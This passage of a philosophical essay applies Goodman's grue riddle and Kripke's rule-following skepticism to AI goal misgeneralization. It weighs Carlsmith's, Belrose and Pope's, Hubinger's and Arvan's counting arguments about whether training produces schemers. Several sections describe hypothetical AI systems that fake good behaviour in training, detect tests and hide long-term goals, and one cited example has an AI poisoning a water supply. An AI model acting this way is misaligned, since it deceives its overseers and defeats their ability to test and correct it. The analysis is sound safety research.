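Kripke's other objection is that dispositions include mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function other than addition, for which 28 is correct, and she has made no mistake. Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. If its dispositions also determined its goal, getting stuck would have been part of that goal. No network could then fail at its goal, and there would be no distinction between a failure of skill and goal misgeneralization.

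Jared Warren tries to repair the account by counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, when Jones is sober, rested and thinking clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that someone who meant a quus-like function but regularly miscalculated it could have the same dispositions. To exclude her, the definition of "normal" would have to include the condition that she means addition.

Defining "normal" is no easier for a network. If only the training cases are normal, every rival goal fits the network's dispositions in those cases. If every possible input is normal, each malfunction on a strange input becomes part of the goal. Designers could choose a set of cases between these extremes, but then their choice would help determine which goal they attribute to the network.

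### What the weights add

Nobody can calculate Jones's dispositions, but anyone who has a network's parameters can calculate how it would respond to a given input. Kripke doubted that even a machine's program settles which function the machine computes. Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) explains that a physical computer realizes its program imperfectly because it can malfunction. This worry is less serious for a network, because engineers can run the same parameters on different chips and compare the outputs. The error objection is harder to answer, because the parameters determine what the network does when its view is upside down, but not whether the result is a mistake.

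Studying how a network produces its output can help determine what it learned. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behavior may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule its behavior fits, but would not explain why.

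Budding therefore adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's account of *tacit knowledge*. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when a common internal mechanism produces all the responses that the rule covers. For example, a network that completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" may use one mechanism for all of them, or it may have memorized each sentence separately. If researchers alter the common mechanism, all the answers change, whereas altering one memorized link changes only one answer. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in a way that an experiment can detect.

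This gives a partial answer to the error objection. An agent might have one component that tracks the coin and another that steers toward the tracked position. If it missed coins because the tracker failed in unfamiliar levels, repairing the tracker would make it collect them. An agent that had only learned to move right would have no tracker to repair. Trinh and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all, which suggests that it had only learned to move right.

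Kripke's skeptic could reply that a component's responses to coins so far fit "coin until 2040, key after that" as well as they fit "coin". Budding accepts that the description of an internal mechanism depends partly on the observer's concepts. David Lewis thought that some properties are natural enough to favor one such description over another. Researchers don't need to rely on his view to test the two descriptions, because they can show the component a key or tell the network that the year is 2041. Any indeterminacy that remains after every possible run and repair makes no difference to what the network does.

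### Rules and shared practice

Kripke proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we stop looking for a fact about Jones. People say that she means plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when her answers differ. Her agreement with the community is not the missing fact either, because according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the skeptical argument covers facts about a speaker's social life as well as her behavior and mind.

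Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, argue that problems of rule-following are central to the alignment problem. In their view, an instruction never fully determines its own use, and people follow instructions in similar ways because they share training, social groups and a culture. Even "leave the room and don't leave the room" could have a use if people had learned to respond by leaving mentally. They suggest that designers control for such shared factors when building training data and guardrails. They treat alignment as a matter of performance, without appeal to shared values or inner goals, so a calculator that divides when asked to add counts as misaligned whether or not it has a goal.

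This approach helps explain what makes one way of carrying out an instruction the intended way, but it is less useful for predicting what a system will do. In the paper's opening example, designers tell an AI to reduce the number of people with cancer, and it poisons the water supply. It had behaved properly in a simulation to protect what the authors call "its real goal". An account based on performance therefore has to include what the AI would do in cases nobody has observed. Barman and colleagues add that other people continually correct a speaker, while a model under test is checked only against a fixed list of judgments. They also note that a shared practice can settle which answers are correct without revealing what ability produces them.

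### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject inner goals more directly. They mainly argue against the idea that AI systems are likely to *scheme*, behaving well in training while secretly pursuing other ends, because so many goals would lead them to do so. They think this reasoning often assumes *goal realism*, the view that a system's goal is a basic part of it that explains its behavior. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they criticize, describes a simple picture of this kind, in which a system applies a general engine for achieving goals to whatever goal is in a separate slot. Belrose and Pope prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that a goal is a label people may use to summarize the resulting behavior.

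Belrose and Pope's most concrete argument is about a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it contains an explicit objective and searches for plans that satisfy it. But its behavior also depends on which plans the language model proposes. With a very large number of proposals, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They do not expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers. So someone could find the objective inside a system and still predict its behavior badly.

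Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Every snap at a fly is also a snap at a small black dot, and both descriptions explain the frog's survival equally well. Fodor assumed that there must be a fact about which one the frog aims at, and concluded that natural selection could not explain that fact. Belrose and Pope follow Alex Rosenberg in rejecting the assumption. In their view, selection only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for networks.

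Carlsmith replied in the comments that explicit goals clearly help explain human behavior. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will get them there. If an AI system reasons about its aims as strategically as people do, he thinks, it has goals in a fairly full sense. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems have goals only in a thin sense.

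Another commenter pointed out that one can reduce goals to internal mechanisms instead of behavior, and that psychologists had good reasons to abandon behaviorism. One of the essay's authors replied that those reasons were poor and that the case for behaviorism is much stronger in AI, because some training algorithms directly make particular actions more or less likely.

Belrose and Pope argue in a footnote that behavior is more basic than goals, because a goal cannot change without changing behavior in some possible situation. The error objection makes this doubtful. One agent might want the coin and always mistake the right-hand wall for it, while another wants to reach the wall. The two could behave identically in every level. But if designers improved the agents' eyesight, the first might start collecting coins and the second would not. Designers keep modifying their systems, so the difference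 can matter in practice.

### What training made a state for

According to teleological theories, the missing fact lies in a system's history. A heart is for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. By the same reasoning, the frog's snap is for catching flies, since flies, not mere dots, fed its ancestors.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use an AI system's history to explain what its outputs mean. They imagine a network that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. Nothing in the weights explains why this number is about her creditworthiness. With different training data, the same initial network could have been trained to assess political affiliation or taste in films. The number is about credit because the programmers trained the network to match the scores human assessors had given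 in millions of past cases. Cappelen and Dever also propose a teleological account of how such a system attributes a property to a person.

On a simple teleological view of goals, the states that drive the CoinRun agent have the function of getting coins, because coins were the only source of reward. The agent therefore has the intended goal and malfunctions when it runs past the coin. This view may settle how to describe the agent's goal, but anyone who relied on it to predict behavior would wrongly expect the agent to go after coins that have been moved.

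In the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so designers could reward reaching the end instead of reaching the coin and give the same rewards at the same moments. Two training runs, one with each reward, would then produce identical networks if they had the same starting parameters and the same random choices. On the simple teleological view, one network's goal would be the coin and the other's would be the end of the level, even though the two would behave identically in every level.

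### The riddle without goals

The disagreement about inner goals does not need a resolution before Goodman's riddle applies to AI, because one can state the riddle for behavior alone. Let $\pi$ be the policy that a network follows and $T$ the set of training cases. Take any other policy $\pi'$ such that

- $\pi'(x) = \pi(x)$ for every case $x$ in $T$, and
- $\pi'(x) \neq \pi(x)$ for at least one case $x$ outside $T$.

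The training record fits both policies, which lead to different behavior in a new case. The record therefore underdetermines which policy the network follows, but this is not indeterminate, because the parameters fix it. Belrose and Pope's reductionism does not solve this problem. They say it is an open question which patterns in the training data will have more influence in out-of-distribution situations.

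An observer with access to the parameters can check what the network does on any particular input, but not on all of them. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take more than $10^{120}$ forms. The observer has to test some inputs and generalize to the rest. As Barman and colleagues argue, success on such tests only lengthens the finite record, and many policies that differ on untested inputs will fit the longer record too.

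## Arguments from the number of rival goals

Some writers draw conclusions about trained AI systems from the number of rival goals alone. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that nobody can ever establish that a language model is aligned. Others argue that advanced AI systems are likely to hide their real goals.

### Arvan's argument

Arvan published his argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarized it for a general audience in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). It draws on both Goodman's riddle and Kripke's skeptic, and goes roughly like this:

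1. A large language model is so complex that researchers have to find out what it has learned mainly by observation, either of its outputs or of the activity inside the network.
2. People can put the model in an endless variety of situations, and researchers can observe it in only a tiny fraction of them.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well. Some of these match the aligned function until a certain future time and then depart from it.
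4. Further testing does not help, because step 3 applies again to any larger body of evidence.
5. So researchers can never reliably infer that a model has learned an aligned function, and misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

In Arvan's example, one function is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. That date passed without any AI system gaining such power, so this function is now harmless, but anyone can write one with a later date.

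Step 5 combines two conclusions. One is that no finite set of observations proves that a model is aligned. This does follow from the earlier steps, and it is as true of models as it is of emeralds. The other conclusion, that misalignment is vastly more probable, does not follow. Let $H_0$ be the aligned function and $H_1, H_2, H_3, \dots$ an endless list of rivals, and suppose that before seeing any evidence someone gives them these probabilities:

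$$P(H_0) = 0.99, \qquad P(H_n) = \frac{0.01}{2^n} \quad \text{for } n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

The infinitely many misaligned rivals get probabilities of 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on, which add up to 1 percent. Every function on the list fits the observations perfectly, so the observations leave these probabilities unchanged. A pessimist could just as consistently start with 1 percent for $H_0$ and 99 percent for the rivals. But the functions can't all have the same probability, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, not 1.

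### Bridges, medicines and people

Steps 2 to 4 apply to much more than language models. If a bridge has carried traffic for fifty years, its record fits the hypothesis that it will carry traffic until 2040 and then collapse. If ten thousand patients have taken a drug safely, their results fit the hypothesis that it is safe only for people who take it before 2040. If the number of such hypotheses were a good reason to distrust a well-tested model, it would be an equally good reason to distrust bridges, medicines and other people, and to expect that the next emerald won't be green.

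Arvan thinks that AI is a special case, partly because of its scale. He points out that a chessboard has only 64 squares but allows more possible games than there are atoms in the universe, and that ChatGPT appears to have around 1.75 trillion parameters. Scale makes step 1 more plausible, because nobody can calculate a large network's behavior from well-understood laws the way engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear. But scale makes no difference to step 3, since there is a different grue-like hypothesis about even a single emerald for every future date.

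He also notes that no safety test has shown how a language model behaves when it really has power over people, for example through control of critical infrastructure. Researchers can only simulate such situations and hope that the results carry over. This concern is serious because having real power could plausibly change what a system does. But it does not depend on the number of rival goals, and would be just as serious if the only alternative to "tell the truth" were "tell the truth until lying is advantageous".

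Arvan's best reason for treating AI differently is that a system can hide its goals. He argues that language models learn to reason strategically, can tell when researchers are testing them, and sometimes deceive. A system with misaligned goals would often serve them best by behaving well until it could act on them. Unlike a bridge, which is no stronger during an inspection, such a system would behave better because it was being watched, so its record would be a biased sample of its behavior. This argument concerns a particular mechanism, so how worried one should be depends on how likely training is to produce such a system and how well the system can tell a test from real use.

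People can also hide their intentions, and some change when they gain power. Arvan accepts the comparison and concludes that society can get adequately aligned AI only in the way it gets adequately aligned people, through police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad behavior. This recommendation conflicts with his own step 5. Deterrence is reliable only if a system keeps responding to incentives as it has before, but infinitely many functions fit its past responses and describe a system that later stops responding. If the number of functions that fit past behavior rules out trusting a safety test, it also rules out trusting deterrence.

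### Carlsmith's strict and hazy counting arguments

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) presents a more careful argument from numbers for scheming, which Belrose and Pope criticize. It considers advanced systems that have goals, understand that they are in training, and get high reward. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins within an *episode*, the stretch of time whose results affect its score. A system could get high reward because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that closely tracks them, or because it wants the reward itself. A schemer might instead want as many paperclips as possible over all time. It collects the coins because it expects high reward to keep its goal from being modified or to help it gain power later.

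A schemer's goal therefore counts as a rival goal even if it has no connection with the task. The goal could equally be staples, or happiness over all time, as long as good behavior in training is a sensible way to pursue it. What Carlsmith calls the *strict counting argument* starts from this wide range:

1. Systems that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of long-term goals and still get high reward.
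3. So among the possible systems that get high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith presents this argument but does not endorse the step from 3 to 4, which assumes that training is equally likely to select any of the individual systems. Suppose Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and nobody knows what food he likes. Someone guessing where he ate last night could assign equal probability to every restaurant or to every cuisine. If Bob loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Similarly, training might favor or disfavor schemers as a class.

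Arguments like this can also go wrong by ignoring how powerful the selection is. Carlsmith points out that almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories build cars all the time. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to a common creationist argument. Creationists observe, for example, that almost none of a protein's possible sequences function, and conclude that a random search could not have found one that does. But natural selection does not search at random. Carlsmith also supposes, for illustration, that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps would offset this ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

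Carlsmith is influenced instead by the *hazy counting argument*. According to this argument, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of goals still matters because it makes scheming worth considering at all. Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that a system behaves well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since only one odd goal leads to it.

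He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and he worries that scheming may seem plausible to him mainly because the people around him take it seriously. The argument also sets no threshold for substantial weight, so someone who gives scheming a probability of 2 percent and someone who gives it 40 percent could both claim to accept the argument.

### The same reasoning about overfitting

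In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope object that similar reasoning wrongly predicts overfitting. A network *overfits* when it does well on its training cases but badly on new ones. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new cases. So there are more ways to overfit than to generalize, and by the strict argument training should nearly always produce a network that overfits, which everyone knows is false.

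Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. It can receive 100 million different pairs of numbers, and there are 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions from pairs to sums is therefore

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

In the experiment they cite, the network trained on only 992 problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all of these right. If training picked one of them at random, the network would on average answer about 5,000 of the remaining problems correctly, or one in 20,000. Fewer than one in $10^{180{,}000{,}000}$ of these functions get even half of the remaining problems right. But networks trained on such problems learn to add numbers they have not seen. Wider networks, which can compute more functions, usually generalize better than narrow ones, although the counting argument implies that they should do worse.

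Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that real networks can compute the bad functions. The researchers trained image classifiers with an extra reward for doing badly on held-out images. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training somehow avoids such networks, even though they were often quite close in parameter space to the network it found, which got 98.5 percent of new images right.

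Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability when there is no known reason to favor any of them. They note that geometry allows a die to come to rest in any orientation, yet dice almost never land on a corner. Without the principle, they see little reason to expect scheming, and they put its probability at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

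Carlsmith replied in the comments that, before anyone had trained such networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting considerable weight. If Bob's city has a thousand movie theaters and a hundred golf courses, and Bob went golfing, this shows that he likes golf, but the number of Chinese restaurants could still help predict where he eats. To draw a conclusion about scheming from the networks' success, one would have to identify what training selects for and show that schemers lack it.

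He also observed that people sometimes spread probability over many possibilities even when nobody has designed a fair lottery. If one of a thousand people in a town committed a murder, and there is no other evidence, it seems reasonable to give each person a low probability of being the murderer. Critics of the indifference principle need to explain why this is sensible and the counting argument is not.

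The overfitting example refutes the strict argument as a general form of reasoning, because it satisfies the same premises but the conclusion is false. It provides much less evidence that a network will have the intended goal. The networks in these experiments did well on new cases similar to their training cases. The CoinRun agent did too, but when Koch and colleagues moved the coin, the agent ran past it. A schemer would also do well on new cases as long as good behavior served its purposes. Belrose and Pope's evidence shows that training is much more likely to produce some functions than others, but many of the rival goals that matter would also lead to good performance on similar new cases.

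### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who has used counting arguments himself, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that one should count programs, and that a single function can correspond to a huge number of them.

Imagine a computer that reads its program from an endless tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A program that is $n$ bits long appears at the start of a fraction $2^{-n}$ of all tapes, and the bits after it make no difference. Now suppose that the training data are points on a straight line. With numbers added for illustration, let the program for the line take 20 bits. A program that memorizes the points takes 40 bits to store them, plus another 100 bits for what it does everywhere else. There is one line and there are $2^{100}$ ways to memorize, but their shares of the tapes are

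$$\text{line: } 2^{-20}, \qquad \text{all memorizers together: } 2^{100} \times 2^{-(40+100)} = 2^{-40}.$$

The line is about a million times as probable as all the memorizers combined. This version of the counting argument correctly implies that networks will generalize.

Hubinger then applied the same count to scheming. He assumed that an aligned system and a schemer have the same knowledge of the world and the same method of searching for plans, and differ only in their goals. Let the aligned goal take 30 bits. Let it take 20 bits to specify that a goal is long-term, and another 15 bits to specify which long-term goal it is. The shares are then

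$$\text{aligned: } 2^{-30}, \qquad \text{each schemer: } 2^{-35}, \qquad \text{all schemers together: } 2^{15} \times 2^{-35} = 2^{-20}.$$

Each particular schemer is less probable than the aligned system, but the schemers as a group are 1,024 times as probable. Hubinger thinks the argument is sound given its assumptions, but accepts that one could dispute the assumption that a long-term goal of some kind takes fewer bits to specify than the aligned goal.

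The conclusion depends entirely on that assumption, because the number of schemers in this example, $2^{15}$, cancels out, just as the number of memorizers, $2^{100}$, did. If the aligned goal took 15 bits instead of 30, it would be 32 times as probable as all the schemers together, even with the same number of schemers. Hubinger's version is therefore an argument about how long the descriptions of goals are, which depends on the language they are written in.

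In the same exchange, Belrose objected that Hubinger's starting point is not indifference, because it gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. Hubinger answered that it treats every bit on the tape equally and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Both are right about the mathematics, but they disagree about what should be treated equally. Belrose also saw no reason to expect reasoning about random tapes to apply to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that applying such theory to real systems is risky, and said he had turned to experiments instead.

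For an actual network, the closest thing to a tape is a setting of all the parameters. Many settings can compute the same function, and the more settings compute a function, the more likely a random draw is to produce it. *Scheming AIs* cites evidence from Mingard and colleagues (2020) that in at least some cases training behaves roughly as if it drew random settings until one fit the data. In those cases, the way training works gives a reason to count settings. The evidence does not establish that the largest models train this way, or what share of their settings would produce a schemer.

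### How the answer depends on the division

A small example shows how much a hypothesis's probability depends on what one counts. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green, and that there are only nine hypotheses about the rest. One is that all emeralds are green. The other eight are that all emeralds are grue, each with the switch at the start of a different year from 2031 to 2038. If all nine are equally probable, "all emeralds are green" has a probability of 1/9.

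An English speaker might instead divide the hypotheses by whether the color of emeralds depends on the date when someone first examines them. If each possibility gets a probability of 1/2, "all emeralds are green" gets 1/2, and the eight other hypotheses share the remaining 1/2.

Suppose a speaker learned "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, with the switch at the start of 2035, and also gives 1/2 to the hypothesis that the same word applies to every emerald and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the word depends on the date. For this speaker, the uniform hypothesis is "all emeralds are grue". Green emeralds are grue if examined before 2035 and bleen if examined later, so "all emeralds are green" is one of eight hypotheses that share the other half.

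A toy example is a tiny network that predicts an emerald's color from the year in which someone first examines it. The network has five parameters, each 0 or 1. If the first two are both 1, its prediction switches from green to blue in one of eight years, which the other three parameters select. Otherwise it always predicts green, and the other three have no effect. Of the 32 possible settings, 24 always predict green, and each of the other eight makes the network switch in a different year.

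| What gets equal probability | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue, switching in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine hypotheses | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Same color or different colors, in English | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Same word or different words, in the grue language | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Each setting of the tiny network | 3/4 | 1/32 |

The observations and hypotheses are the same in every row. The rule is also the same in the second and third rows, but the answers are opposite because the speakers start from different words. Goodman's point about basic words therefore also applies to probabilities based on uniformity.

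The last row has one advantage over the others, because the settings exist whatever words people use. But a network built to switch unless its first two parameters were both 1 would predict green in only 8 of its 32 settings, or 1/4. The right row for a real network depends on how that network works and how training selects among its settings, and the number of hypotheses doesn't determine either.

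What all these calculations need is a *measure*, a rule that gives every set of goals a size, so that the sizes of separate sets add up and the total is 1. Write $\mu$ for the measure, $I$ for the intended goal and $F$ for the set of all goals that fit the training record perfectly, including $I$. If $\mu$ gives the probability of each goal before the record is known, then afterwards

$$P(I \mid \text{training record}) = \frac{\mu(I)}{\mu(F)}.$$

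This formula does not include the number of goals in $F$. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals needs a measure, and says he uses "count" only as a loose substitute for one.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The question came up again after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. The book's companion website argues that an AI would pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. One defender of the book illustrated this with a picture of irregular shapes that all pass the same test but otherwise look quite different from what the programmers intended.

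A critic in the online discussion that followed replied that this story leaves out the bias of neural networks toward simple functions. If someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads, its chance of heads is very probably close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. Similarly, countless policies would fit CoinRun levels in which a few of the coins had been moved but do something bizarre in other levels, yet agents trained on such levels mostly learned to go for the coin. The critic added that if the number of functions made training unpredictable, it would be hard to explain how developers build useful assistants.

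The book's defenders accepted that the bias exists but thought it too weak to solve the problem. The simplest function that fits the training data may not be the one the designers wanted, and it may look strange to them because the data contain regularities that people do not notice. Image classifiers, for instance, sometimes rely on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to a human viewer.

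The critic agreed that this happens, but considered it a different problem. Researchers can study and change data that point to an unintended function, but better data would help much less if training picks more or less at random from a vast number of functions. The critic did not claim that superhuman AI would be safe, and accepted that a more sophisticated counting argument might succeed.

Another participant said that one can count goals and weight each by its probability, and that most of the weight falls on goals that differ from human values under every reasonable measure he could define. He thereby concedes that the number of goals supports no conclusion until each goal has a weight. To support his claim, someone would have to state a particular measure, calculate how much weight it gives the intended goal, and provide evidence that real training follows it.

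## Simplicity and the language in which it is measured

In Hubinger's calculation, the number of schemers cancelled out, and the result depended on how many bits it takes to describe each goal. This suggests a more hopeful argument. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", and most intended goals seem simpler than their grue-like variants. If training favors simple hypotheses, it should favor intended goals too. But the argument needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't just reflect the measurer's vocabulary.

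### Description length

The standard measure is *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defines it, the description length of a string of symbols $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ on a chosen reference machine $U$:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

The machine must be *universal*, meaning that it can simulate any other computer, and for most purposes one can think of it as a programming language. A million zeros have a short description because a one-line program can print them, while a million coin flips almost always need a program about as long as the list of flips.

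Hypotheses and goals also have description lengths when written as programs. A Python function that always returns "green" is shorter than one that returns "green" if the year is before 2040 and "blue" otherwise. *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method of prediction from the 1960s, gives programs the same weights as Hubinger's random tape does. Each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, so a 50-bit clause makes a hypothesis about $10^{15}$ times less probable.

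However, in a programming language whose built-in colors are grue and bleen, the function for grue is shorter, because the function for green needs the clause about 2040.

### The invariance theorem

Defenders of description length have a theorem to answer this with. For any two universal languages $P$ and $Q$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_P(x) - K_Q(x)| \le c.$$

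The proof uses an interpreter for $Q$ written in $P$. Putting it in front of any program in $Q$ gives a program in $P$, so $K_P(x)$ is at most $K_Q(x)$ plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for $P$ written in $Q$ gives the same bound with $P$ and $Q$ swapped, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on $x$, so the same $c$ works for every string.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies this to LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. If the constant is 10,000 bits, and one string takes a million bits to describe in Python while another takes two million, the first will also have the shorter description in LISP.

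However, a change of language can reverse which of two particular hypotheses is shorter. If $a$ is shorter than $b$ by $d$ bits in one language, then in another $a$ may be up to $c$ bits longer than before and $b$ up to $c$ bits shorter, so the theorem guarantees the same order only if $d$ is greater than $2c$. For green and grue, $d$ is the length of a clause about a date. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) warns that the constant $c$ can be arbitrarily large. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov hoped that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That would be close enough to give the text of *War and Peace* a practically unique complexity, but not to settle whether green is simpler than grue.

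The rule "prefer the simplest hypothesis" excludes nothing unless the language is fixed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity. If each hypothesis with probability $\nu$ is given a code of about $\log_2(1/\nu)$ bits, the more probable hypotheses have shorter codes. Even Solomonoff's prior can take any shape on strings up to a given length, depending on the choice of reference machine.

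A theorem also supports the possible reply that the choice of language doesn't matter in the long run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers a learner that averages the forecasts of many predictors, each with a starting weight $w$. A forecast's *log loss* is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. The learner's total log loss never exceeds that of any single predictor by more than $-\log_2 w$, however long the sequence.

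A learner whose language has "grue" as a basic term might give "all emeralds are green" a weight of $2^{-30}$ and nearly all the rest to "all emeralds are grue". In total, it loses at most 30 bits more than a learner that started with the green hypothesis, which is negligible over millions of forecasts. But the two hypotheses make the same predictions until 2040, so the learner loses all 30 bits on the first emerald after that, which it predicts with near certainty will be blue. For a trained system, the equivalent of that emerald could be its first chance to do something catastrophic.

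Sterkenburg also uses an argument of Hilary Putnam's to argue that no prediction method is universal. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence with two possible outcomes at each step, always choosing an outcome to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the predictor never learns it. Every usable method therefore fails on some patterns, and choosing a method amounts to assuming that those patterns won't occur.

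### Is grue a problem only for small cases?

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who compared safety training to Goodman's riddle, had discussed the riddle some years earlier in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He doesn't think computer science solves it, and he sees the question of why "grue" fits the world poorly as more about the world than about human concepts. But he thinks it helps to separate how fast descriptions grow as problems get larger from the fixed amount that a language adds to their length.

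Someone with words for grue and bleen but not for green and blue might need descriptions ten times as long, because every mention of green takes a whole phrase. If the language allows definitions, defining "green" once and reusing it reduces the overhead to a fixed number of bits. Either way, the vocabulary hardly affects whether descriptions grow polynomially or exponentially with the size of the problem. Only a difference in expressive power can change growth from one to the other. For example, someone who had never learned about differential equations would see Newton's mechanics as a huge table of precomputed solutions, no neater than the ancient system of epicycles.

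Growth matters because of a theorem by Leslie Valiant. Suppose the true rule belongs to a set $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses that the learner is willing to consider. Then

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

random examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, that every hypothesis in $\mathcal{H}$ that fits them all is right about at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of future cases. If every hypothesis has a 100-bit description, there are at most $2^{100}$ of them, and about 7,400 examples give 99 percent accuracy with 99 percent confidence. If a clumsy vocabulary forces the learner to allow for 1,000-bit descriptions, it needs about 70,000. That is a nuisance, but it doesn't make learning impossible.

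Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter in predicting the color of emeralds, but he calls grue a "small-n effect" that becomes less important as learning problems get more complicated.

This reply works for the total length of a description but not for the difference in length between two competing descriptions. Suppose a system's whole policy takes a trillion bits to describe, and a clause that switches its goal in 2040 takes another 50. Those 50 bits are a negligible share of the total, but if each bit halves the probability, the version without the clause is about $10^{15}$ times as probable as the version with it. In a language where the switching version is 50 bits shorter, that version is more probable by the same factor. Making the rest of the policy more complicated doesn't change this ratio.

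Valiant's theorem doesn't help to choose between rivals either, as a small example from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and a learner sees that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, which takes 0 to 0. Another function that fits, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, is

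$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

which takes 0 to 9. One might prefer the obvious guess because it is one of only 361 straight lines. But the other function also belongs to a set of 361, the cubics that begin with $x^3 - 4x^2$. Whoever settled on either set in advance would get the same guarantee from the theorem, provided the true function was in it.

### Counting the link to measurement

Another way to break the tie is to ask what people can measure. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, starts from an extreme version of the problem. Any theory, however complicated, can be written as one very short assumption, $\Xi = 0$, by inventing a symbol $\Xi$ that stands for everything the theory asserts.

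Scorzato answers that a theory must also list the quantities it assumes people can measure directly. A single direct measurement gives a value and a margin of error around it. If the margin is a region in several dimensions, the region must be *convex*, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A thermometer can give a reading of 20 degrees plus or minus 1, but "either 20 plus or minus 1 or 30 plus or minus 1" is not the result of one direct measurement. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. He then defines the *epistemic complexity* of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation.

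Suppose a gemologist first examines an emerald very close to midnight, when grue switches, and her clock may be a minute off. In ordinary terms, her result is one connected region: green, and first examined between 11:59 and 12:01. In the language of grue and bleen, the same region is in two pieces: "grue and before midnight, or bleen and after midnight". So she calculated grue from a color and a time rather than measuring it directly.

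In answer to the objection that someone could build a grue detector, Scorzato argues that the detector would have to either report a larger margin of error, which makes the theory less accurate, or rely on new physical laws and new measurable quantities, which make the theory longer. He also notes the practical problem that, long after the switch, nobody can tell whether a green emerald is grue or bleen unless someone recorded when it was first examined.

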